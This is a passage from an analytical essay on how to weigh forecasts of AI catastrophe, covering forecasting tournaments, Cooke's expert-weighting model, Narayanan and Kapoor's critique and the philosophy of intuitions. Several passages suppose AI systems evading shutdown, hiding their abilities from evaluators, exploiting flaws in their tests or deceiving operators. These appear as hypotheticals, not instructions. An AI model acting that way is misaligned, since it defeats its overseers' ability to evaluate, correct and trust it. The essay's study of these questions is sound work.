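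So within about two weeks, the same evaluator published results that each side could say it had expected. Both may be right, since AI can accelerate measurable research while remaining poor at judgement. But neither result was a crux between the two sides unless one had given it a low probability beforehand. Outsiders also have trouble checking the acceleration estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

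### Agreeing about 2030 and disagreeing about 2100

Short-term questions can separate long-run views only if those views imply different short-term outcomes. In the 2023 study, the two groups' forecasts mostly diverged later. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, which the concerned group expected in 2045 and the sceptics in 2450. The sceptics thought that important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely.

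The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The set included extinction through AI, AI halving the human population, and AI reducing average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. These are the medians:

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
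| Never in that period | 60% | 70% |

(Medians of separate answers need not add up to 100%.) Over the whole period, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics 30%, so much of the dispute seems to be about timing. But these figures are close partly because they combine very different outcomes. The median probability that powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12% for the concerned group and about 0.02% for the sceptics. For a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI, the sceptics' median was higher, at 4% against 2%.

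Opposed starting assumptions lay behind the difference in timing. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and thought many things would have to go wrong for humans to die out. The concerned group started from the record of more intelligent species, such as humans, driving others extinct, and thought survival would require many things to go right. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out this century, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves. Several more years of rapid AI progress would be compatible with either assumption.

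### How a view can absorb any result

Even a well-chosen prediction can fail to test a view if its holder can reconcile either result with that view. Suppose an evaluator finds that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown. A concerned person may take this as confirmation, but some concerned participants said they would be reassured, because it would show that evaluators were catching the danger in time. If the evaluator finds nothing, the concerned person can relax or argue that the most dangerous systems would hide their abilities. A commenter on the conditional trees study asked why the experts were so sure that a visible warning would mean a higher risk of extinction, when it might frighten governments into acting.

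Rapid economic growth was an equally ambiguous sign of risk. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%, one of the widest gaps in the study. Yet ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI had arrived, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI.

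Each of these readings may be reasonable, but nobody can hold all of them at once. If finding the abilities would make someone more worried, not finding them has to make her less worried, even if she can explain the result afterwards. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that dangerous AI would hide its abilities. She expects evaluators to find them by 2030 with a probability of 60% if it does not hide them and 5% if it does, which gives 32.5% overall. A sceptic puts the probability at 1%. If evaluators find nothing, the odds on her view against the sceptic's should fall by about a third. She should also suspect concealment more than before, but that does not reverse the fall. If she claimed to have expected concealment all along, she would wrongly reduce the fall to 4%.

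Scientists who test theories of consciousness face the same problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration, describes how a theory that does not bear directly on an experiment needs extra assumptions to yield a prediction, and its supporters then have little confidence in that prediction. Looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can also lead researchers to peripheral questions. AI forecasters make a similar trade-off between relevance and testability when they pick a question because it will resolve by 2030.

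A forecaster can guard against these adjustments by recording four numbers before the event: her present estimate, the probability of the crux, and her estimate after each answer. She should also list the explanations for a failed prediction that she already takes seriously, and how likely she thinks each one is. Her opponent should do the same for a question with identical wording, because when asked whether a system might resist shutdown, someone who expects AI to be dangerous will imagine a frightening case and a sceptic will imagine a technicality. If they imagine different events, they will seem to disagree about how to interpret the evidence when they may only have read the question differently.

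## Turning short-term track records into weights

If forecasters record their predictions in advance, others can score them later and could then give the more accurate forecasters more weight on unresolved questions, including those about 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends finding out which kinds of forecaster best predict AI progress and weighting longer-range forecasts accordingly. The review says that track records improve accuracy on ordinary questions, but that using them on long-range questions is an open problem. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

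### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the best-known way of turning scores into weights in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Analysts have used it to assess risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. They first ask each expert seed questions about quantities whose true values they know or will soon know but the expert does not. For each quantity, the expert gives three figures that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These figures divide the possible answers into four bands. If she is well calibrated, the true values should fall in those bands about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

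Her calibration score measures how well her results fit that pattern. The analyst calculates s × ln(s/p) for each of the four bands, where s is the share of true values that landed in the band and p is the share that should have, then adds up the results and multiplies the sum by 2N, where N is the number of seed questions. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that large by chance, approximated using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A separate information score rises as her ranges narrow. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off.

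Here are three invented experts who have answered 20 seed questions:

| Expert | True values in each band | Outside the 5–95% range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 3 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 84% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 16% |
| C | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 12 | 0.000001 | 2.5 | 0% |

Suppose A puts the chance of some AI catastrophe at 1%, B at 10% and C at 30%. A plain average gives 13.7%, and Cooke's weights give 2.4%.

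C's narrow ranges make no real difference to C's weight, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of a million, while one information score is seldom more than a few times another. The weights also depend on the number of seed questions. If the analyst had asked 40 and everyone's results had kept the same proportions, B's calibration score would have fallen to 0.006 and B's weight to under 2%. B would be no worse a forecaster, but the extra questions would make it more certain that B is imperfectly calibrated. The weights can therefore greatly exaggerate differences in skill.

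The model also depends on seed questions that resemble the ones the analyst cares about. For AI, the available seed questions are about things like benchmark scores, revenue and adoption over the next year or two.

### Thirty-eight resolved questions

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Those 38 covered biological and nuclear weapons, clean energy and AI, and superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

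The median of many participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. This improvement was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so on these questions combining forecasts helped much more than picking the best group would have.

Individuals also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A high score on such questions partly reflects a habit of expecting little change, which people worried about AI consider dangerous.

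On AI the habit failed. These are the probabilities that each group gave to four outcomes that did happen:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
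| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The four outcomes surprised both groups, especially the superforecasters. All four reflect the fact that language models improved faster than expected, so they are not independent evidence. If they were independent, a reader could multiply the ratios and conclude that the evidence favours the experts' view of AI progress by 65 to 1. Starting from even odds, she would put 98% of her weight on the experts. If the outcomes amount to a single surprise, the ratio is between 2 and 4 to 1, and she would put 68% to 79% on the experts.

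Experts may also have done better on AI because they generally expect more progress in their own fields. Experts forecast that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' forecast was 60 times the true amount and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Optimism about technology would make experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on these two questions, even if they had no special insight into AI.

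#### The missing correlation

The institute also tested whether accurate forecasters held different views about the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. With 169 participants, its margin of error is about ±0.15, and for the 30 or so AI experts alone it is about ±0.36. Scores based on 38 questions, several of them related, are also a noisy measure of skill. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between people (an assumed figure), a true correlation of 0.27 would show up as 0.15. Suppose also that one standard deviation in participants' risk estimates is a factor of ten. A correlation of 0.27 would then mean that people one standard deviation more skilled than average typically gave estimates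 that were higher, or lower, by a factor of 1.9. The result therefore makes a strong link between skill and risk estimates unlikely, but doesn't rule out a twofold difference.

It also cannot show whether skill helps with long-run questions. Good short-run forecasters might have disagreed about 2100 because skill is useless at that range, or because 38 questions could not identify the people who had it. Either way, when accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold much the same spread of views, giving the accurate ones more weight barely moves the average. A steep scheme like Cooke's could still move it a long way by concentrating the weight on a handful of people, but the direction would be mostly luck.

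### Forecasts that events have overtaken

The record has grown since then. Epoch AI, with two other groups, analysed forecasts that 421 people had made about AI in 2025. Most of those with AI experience had five years of it or less, and half of all respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These are their medians:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
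|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

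The forecasters did well on most benchmarks and badly on revenue and public opinion. Some also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value, much as Cooke's experts do. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench contained the true value, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected such machines later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI suggests this is because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that they are weak evidence of how close such machines are.

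The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has been too cautious at least twice. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its members forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so the score is only a rough measure of the model's ability. The forecast still missed, because it was about the score itself.

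Forecasts of time horizons were only slightly more accurate. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, panellists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. AI had made most of the progress that experts expected by the end of December in under three weeks.

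In 2025 the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved at the time. The median expert gave a 60% chance, while a quarter gave less than 30% and a quarter more than 81%, according to Murphy and colleagues. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which contains a proof by an internal AI system that the equations of fluid motion can break down. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with its model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann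 Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that both the statement and the proof are correct.

A 60% forecast of something that happens is a decent one, and an expert who said 81% beats one who said 30% by a factor of only 2.7. The event came roughly a year after the experts answered, which was more surprising than that it happened at all. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% over fifteen years would mean about 6% in any one year, and most experts probably expected the chance to start lower and rise. Nobody asked them for a date, so the score for this question will leave out most of what they got wrong.

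Weighting the panellists by accuracy would do little to correct errors that nearly all of them share. Past records can also go out of date. According to the April 2026 review, machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated benchmark progress in a forecasting experiment that began in 2021. By the second year the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated it. Yet by spring 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Giving superforecasters less weight because they used to underestimate AI progress would correct for a bias they may no longer have.

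### A hundred million questions

Narayanan and Kapoor think that no realistic track record could show whose estimates of extinction deserve trust. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always states it, and G does too unless it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%. True probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G answer different sets of questions. They calculate that each forecaster would have to answer about a hundred million questions before F had a 95% chance of getting a better logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. With the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between forecast and outcome, each would have to answer about a trillion.

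The logarithmic figure comes from comparing a tiny advantage with a lot of luck. Call G's minimum ε, here 0.01. F and G differ only on the share ε of events whose true probability p is lower than that. On such an event F's expected advantage is

p × ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)),

which averages about ε/4. Spread over all events, the advantage is ε²/4, or 0.000025 a question. Luck gives a single score a variance of about 0.25, so after N questions each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(0.5/N). F's advantage has to be 1.645 times that for a 95% chance of coming out ahead, which requires

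N = 0.5 × (1.645 / 0.000025)², or about 2 billion.

Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of a hundred million is an order-of-magnitude estimate that leaves out the constants, so it is, if anything, too low for the case they describe.

But that case is an unusually hard one. If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck affects both equally and cancels out. The evaluator can also choose to ask only about rare events:

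| Questions | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster, true probabilities from 0% to 100% | About 2 billion |
| Same for both, true probabilities from 0% to 100% | About 110,000 |
| Same for both, true probabilities all below 1% | About 1,100 |

An even simpler test needs only one forecaster. If she gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, her forecasts are probably too high, because there would be only a 5% chance of that if they were right. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable". But most track records consist of average scores on everyday questions, and it is undetectable in those.

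A weaker version of their conclusion still holds. Showing that someone who says one in 10,000 is poorly calibrated would take about 30,000 events instead of 300. Asking a forecaster 300 questions about, say, coups and bank failures would show how she handles small probabilities in general, but not whether she understands AI. If she habitually said 1% when she should have said much less, a reader could reasonably lower her estimate of AI extinction to correct for that.

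Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring pushes estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens can never recover, so they think someone unsure of a small risk will do best to report the high end of her range. This is only partly right. If she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, she does best to report the average, about 0.5%. That is also the probability she ought to hold, so the score has not distorted her estimate. They acknowledge in a footnote that the incentive is to report the mean, but complain there that people may take the number for a median.

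### Checks that need no outcome

Reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used for its long-run questions, compares forecasts with other people's forecasts instead of with events. Researchers had earlier tested it on the effects of Covid-19 policies, and the forecasts were as good as those made under ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess one another's answers. They doubt that effort helps much in forecasting human extinction from AI, because there is so little evidence. The tournament has also published its medians, so future participants can score well by staying close to them. Later estimates might then agree more closely even if nobody has learned more about AI.

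Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, an error that reciprocal scoring penalises. One explanation is that they mostly hear from people who share their views, which would be a reason to discount their sense of how strong the case for worry is. But someone who misjudges their colleagues' views can still be right about AI, and a group whose members all overestimate a risk tenfold will predict one another's forecasts very well.

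A person's probabilities can also contradict one another. For example, extinction by 2050 cannot be more likely than extinction by 2100, since the second includes the first. Nor can extinction be more likely than a broader category of catastrophe that includes it. Someone who gives 4% for 2050 and 3% for 2100 would get a better total Brier score by changing both to 3.5%, whether humanity died out before 2050, between 2050 and 2100, or not by 2100. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for every contradictory set of probabilities, there is a consistent set that scores better whatever happens.

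The improvement is guaranteed but can be very small. If humanity survives, this forecaster's total squared error falls from 0.0025 to 0.00245. A person who knows nothing can also be consistent by saying 50% for both dates. An evaluator can use contradictions to find careless answers and then ask the person which number they meant. But a low rate of contradictions is a poor reason to give a person's view of 2100 more weight.

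#### When the question is about other forecasters

Some panel questions combine a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel. The question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, for example, asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The institute first presented the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, then corrected its report after readers noticed the mistake.

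The difference will matter when the institute scores the answers. Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She thinks 90% of the panel would recognise it if it came, and 15% would claim to see it if it did not. She should then expect 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%, or 30%, of the panel to report rapid progress. If she misreads the question and writes 20%, her score in 2030 will partly reflect that mistake. Even if she writes 30%, her score will partly reflect how well she knows her fellow panellists.

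The institute asked in this way because a forecast of "rapid progress" can be scored only if someone decides whether it happened, and the panel can serve as the judge. The 2022 tournament included a similar question, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A cleaner design would ask panellists for their own probability as well as their prediction of the panel's verdict. Only the prediction could be scored, but readers would know what the probability meant.

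### From capabilities to catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably predict further milestones well. They deny that this record makes the person's forecasts about extinction any more credible. They compare such a person to a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record would not lead anyone to take that announcement seriously.

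The comparison is a little unfair, because AI's capabilities bear on the argument about catastrophe, while elections have no bearing on an argument about aliens. An AI that could not do much could not take over. Some habits of good forecasters, such as checking base rates and revising in small steps, should also help with many subjects. Still, the 2025 survey suggests that skill in one subject may not carry over even to a related one. Its respondents were nearly right about FrontierMath but wrong by a factor of almost two about revenue, even though revenue is much more closely related to benchmarks than extinction is and they were forecasting only a year ahead. Those results describe the group's median, so a better test would be whether the individuals who did best on benchmarks also did best on revenue and public opinion. The survey's organisers could check this using the answers they hold.

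A reader can avoid treating skill as all or nothing by applying the track record only to the steps it covers. Suppose experts see a 70% chance of AI powerful enough to be dangerous by 2070 and superforecasters 40% (both figures are invented). If such AI arrives, the experts put extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%, as they did in the survey after the tournament. The reader decides from the record on AI benchmarks to give the experts four times as much weight on capabilities, and ignores extinction by other routes:

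| Experts' weight on capabilities | Experts' weight on consequences | Chance of dangerous AI | Extinction if it arrives | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 50% | 64% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 5% | 3.2% |

The experts' better record on capabilities raises her estimate from 1.9% to 2.2%. It reaches 3.2% only if she also assumes that people who foresaw how fast AI would improve have a better idea of what it will do to humanity. None of the questions resolved so far tests that assumption.

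## Whether discounting every unchecked intuition leaves anything to judge with

Refusing to extend the experts' better record on AI benchmarks to questions about extinction is also an untested judgement, and so is trusting experts and superforecasters equally on those questions. A critic of discounting can extend this point until nothing is left to reason with:

1. Nobody has compared intuitions about the long-run effects of AI with enough outcomes to show how accurate they are.
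2. An intuition that nobody has checked should get no weight.
3. Choosing a reference class, the structure of a model or a crux takes intuitions of this kind.
4. Judging that AI's long-run effects are too unpredictable for intuition also takes one.
5. So anyone who gives unchecked intuitions no weight has no estimate of the risk left, high or low, and no grounds for discounting either.

The argument for discounting unchecked intuitions applies to sceptics as much as to people who worry about AI. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million has also judged which past cases resemble AI. She can't get a neutral figure from mathematics alone. If she treats every possible outcome as equally likely, listing "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gives a risk of 50%, but splitting catastrophe into a takeover, an engineered plague and a war gives 75%. She needs judgement to choose between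 the two lists.

Step 4 is weaker than it looks, because psychologists have studied when intuition is reliable. Kahneman and Klein drew on that research to conclude that reliable intuition requires regular cues and prompt feedback. We can tell without relying on intuition that feedback on predictions about 2100 will come late. We still need judgement to decide how far findings about clinicians and fire commanders apply to intuitions about AI.

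### Calibrating intuitions before trusting them

Philosophers have argued about step 2 for decades, because much of their evidence consists of intuitions about imagined cases. George Bealer, in his half of Bealer and Strawson's *The Incoherence of Empiricism* (1992), describes a driver who passes thousands of white poodles that look like sheep from the road. She believes there is a sheep in the pasture, and by chance there is one, hidden among the poodles. Her belief is true and justified, but intuitively she doesn't know it. Cases like this persuaded most philosophers that knowledge is more than justified true belief, even though nobody has an instrument for detecting knowledge that could confirm the intuition.

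In 1998 Robert Cummins argued that philosophers should not trust intuitions until they can calibrate them. Irikefe explains Cummins's comparison with Galileo's telescope in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*. When Galileo's opponents asked whether the mountains on the moon were artefacts of the telescope, the right response was to point it at objects of known size and shape. Cummins thought philosophers could test intuitions about knowledge this way only if they already had a complete theory of knowledge that did not depend on intuitions. They would then no longer need the intuitions, so he concluded that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

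The usual objection to requiring an independent check on every intuition is that the same demand would rule out nearly everything people believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if every source of belief needs an independent check, then the source used to check it needs one too, and the process never ends. *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of Michael Huemer's book *Ethical Intuitionism*, applies the demand to perception, memory and reasoning. Nobody could then trust any of them, including the reasoning that led to this conclusion.

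Alston shows how the problem arises for perception in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Suppose you say there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. I can check by looking, examining a photograph or reading an instrument, but I use my eyes each time. If I check a large sample of such beliefs and find that 97% are true, I have still relied on perception to show that perception is reliable. Alston thinks the sample can still justify my trust, as long as people may believe what they see without first proving that sight is reliable. But he accepts that it could not convince anyone who really doubted their senses.

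*Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting circular support has worse consequences than Alston thought. One worry is that a fortune-teller could vouch for a crystal ball by asking it whether its past answers were right. So the replies to Cummins show that people must trust some sources without independent proof, but they don't show which ones.

### Why forecasts need more checking than perception

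Bealer's defence of intuition does not cover an expert's feeling about where AI will lead. He counts something as an intuition only if it seems as though it must be true, such as that if a statement is true, its denial is false. He excludes the expectation that a house will fall if someone digs away its foundations, and a hunch about which hand holds a coin. An expert's sense that AI will escape human control is much more like these two.

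Forecasts also differ from perception because we can check many of them without relying on the forecaster. Forecasters resemble scientific instruments in this respect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia grants that demanding calibration is quite plausible for instruments. Cummins's demand is therefore more reasonable for AI forecasts than for the philosophical intuitions he had in mind.

Bealer has another argument that does bear on step 3. Someone who accepts only observations as evidence still has to decide what counts as an observation and what makes one explanation simpler than another. If her intuitions about these starting points are unreliable, everything she builds on them will be too. Someone who accepts only base rates must likewise judge which past cases are comparable, though she can limit how much depends on that judgement by trying several reference classes.

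Disagreement is another reason to discount intuitions about AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a sceptic makes a better case by giving positive reasons to think a source unreliable than by objecting that nobody has checked it. In philosophy, people's intuitions conflict less than one might expect. Irikefe cites a study in 23 countries in which roughly 70% to 90% of people gave the standard answer to a story similar to the one about the sheep.

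AI experts agree much less. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament ran from 0.25% to 12% for extinction by 2100. Whatever the right figure is, at least a quarter of these experts are wrong by a factor of about seven or more. We can't tell whether the worried or the unworried experts are wrong, so the spread is a reason to discount both.

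### Giving intuitions some weight

The simplest reply to the objection is to deny step 2, since we can give an unchecked intuition little weight rather than none. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, treats philosophical intuitions this way, as evidence that a good enough theory can outweigh. He argues that the definition of knowledge as justified true belief may be right despite the counterexamples. He points out that people once thought of whales as fish, and that for thousands of years slavery seemed acceptable to many. In his view, a theory that contradicts nearly all our intuitions is false, but a simple and systematic theory can be right even if it contradicts some of them, especially weaker ones or those whose errors it can explain.

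Huemer gives more weight to intuitions that are strong, widely shared, simple in content and less open to bias. Strength is a poor guide to whether a forecast is accurate, for the reason Kahneman and Klein give, but the other criteria are more useful. "People might struggle to control a system that plans better than they do" is a fairly simple claim, and many people on both sides accept it. "AI will probably take over within three years" combines that claim with others about the pace of research, the motives of AI systems and the response of governments, so it can be wrong in many more ways.

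Weatherson also observes that we have no intuitions about some questions. Few of us have any feeling about what 643 × 721 is, although we can easily tell that 12 is too low. Similarly, someone may feel that the risk from AI is serious without having any intuition that it is 3% rather than 6%. If she is asked for a number and says 3%, the exact figure may be little more than a guess.

Doubt about how much weight an intuition deserves doesn't reduce that weight to zero, though a critic can object that the weight is itself an unchecked judgement and so needs discounting too. In the earlier case, an expert says 50% and the base rate is 2%. If the reader thinks the right weight for the expert's figure is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the average weight is 0.5. Applying it in log-odds gives her an estimate of 12.5%, the same as if she had been sure of 0.5. Her estimate would fall to the base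 rate only if she kept halving the weight. That would treat zero as the safe answer, though nobody has shown that zero is the right weight either.

### Borrowing support from nearby questions

Step 1 is also too sweeping, because some intuitions about AI have indirect support. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues, whose 2012 paper Irikefe discusses, propose "extrapolative calibration", which requires checking an instrument on part of the subject and explaining, from how it works, why it should be accurate on the rest.

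Galileo could test his telescope on towers but not on the moon's mountains, and his opponent Martin Horky exploited the possibility that it might work differently on the heavens. Trusting what it showed of the moon required both the tests on towers and a reason to think it worked the same way on the heavens. Similarly, a forecaster's record on AI benchmarks supports their forecasts of catastrophe only if there is a reason to think the same skill applies.

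It is fairly easy to explain why some unchecked intuitions deserve weight. An engineer who has often seen models exploit flaws in their tests has had feedback on how trained systems misbehave. If developers train the next generation in much the same way, her expectation that it will also exploit flaws deserves considerable weight. Her feeling that governments will react too late deserves less, because her experience gives her no special knowledge of governments.

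Irikefe would trust intuitions only about imagined cases that could easily happen in the world as it is. Such cases need not be likely. Winning a lottery is extremely improbable but would take only a few balls falling differently, whereas teleportation would require different laws of physics. By this standard, an intuition about an AI agent deceiving its operator next year deserves more trust than one about a century of rule by superintelligent machines. Irikefe would still rely on experiments to settle the matter, since even intuitions about ordinary cases can be wrong.

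People may not check something even when they can. Irikefe cites a survey in which nearly 700 Americans saw photographs of the crowds at two presidential inaugurations and said which was larger. Donald Trump's was plainly half empty, but 15% of his voters chose it, compared with 3% of people who had not voted. Some of those voters may have known better and answered out of loyalty. An AI researcher with a public position to defend, whether alarmed or reassuring, has a similar reason to misreport or misread the evidence.

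### Discounting everyone equally

Another reply accepts that all these intuitions deserve a discount but denies step 5, that nothing useful remains. If everyone's estimates move by the same fraction toward the same point, people become less confident but their order stays the same. To test this, we can move the tournament's median estimates of extinction by 2100 halfway, in log-odds, toward each of Freitas-Groff's two overall base rates:

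| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discount | 3% | 0.38% |
| Halfway to a base rate of 4% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Halfway to a base rate of 0.03% | 0.30% | 0.11% |

The experts remain the more worried group in every row, but the discount is not neutral, because its effect depends on the base rate. Discounting toward a base rate of 4% barely changes the experts' estimate but more than triples the superforecasters'. Discounting toward 0.03% cuts the experts' estimate by 90% and the superforecasters' by about 70%. Someone who already believed 0.03% could recommend any discount toward that rate without changing her own estimate.

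Discounting can also change the order of different risks, because a uniform discount preserves rankings only among estimates that get the same treatment. Suppose a planner estimates the chance of an AI disaster at 10% by intuition and of a severe flood at 3% from long records. She leaves the flood estimate alone and moves the AI estimate halfway toward a base rate of 0.1% on a logarithmic scale, to about 1%. She now ranks the flood as the more likely disaster, entirely because of the base rate and weight she chose.

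### Who has to justify an estimate

If no estimate is well founded, we might still decide what to do by asking who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric" because governments must justify the burdens they impose, such as a ban on open models, which would burden everyone who benefits from them. Advocates of restrictions on AI rely on high estimates, so on this view they must justify those estimates and answer the charge that the estimates are biased upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would scrutinise low estimates just as closely if anyone used them to justify restrictions.

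This is a rule about what governments may do, not about how likely a catastrophe is, just as a court can acquit for lack of evidence without showing that the defendant is innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on their essay objected that uncertainty cuts both ways, and that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident in that claim either. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that someone can know a policy makes things worse without knowing how bad things are. But predicting how a restriction would affect an unprecedented technology also takes judgement, so they would need to give the same kind of justification they ask of others.

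Sometimes the burden of proof falls on the people creating a risk rather than on those who want restrictions. Governments make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before selling it, because patients would suffer from a mistake. People who worry about AI can argue that its developers also impose a risk on others. Who should bear the burden for AI depends partly on how bad it would be to restrict it needlessly or to allow something harmful, and on whether either mistake could be reversed. People disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the risk.

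#### Deferring to other people

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky argues against "modest epistemology", his name for the policy of adopting the average view of informed people instead of trusting one's own intuition. He argues that general reasons for self-doubt apply to people who are right as well as to people who are wrong. His best-known example is his belief that the Bank of Japan was keeping money too tight. The bank's experts disagreed, and he thinks later events showed he was right. He prefers to judge the arguments directly and to learn from bets and predictions how far to trust himself.

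Gregory Lewis defended modesty the same year. He argues that a person who disagrees with equally informed people needs some reason besides her own conviction to think she is right. She can still report her own impression, as long as she keeps it separate from the view she reaches after considering everyone else's. Geoffrey Hinton's two figures fit this advice.

Yudkowsky's example is a single success that he chose himself, so it is weak evidence that he can generally tell when to overrule experts. But deferring to experts gives less guidance on AI than on monetary policy, because people disagree about who the AI experts are. Someone who defers to AI researchers will reach very different conclusions from someone who defers to superforecasters.

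### A range in place of a number

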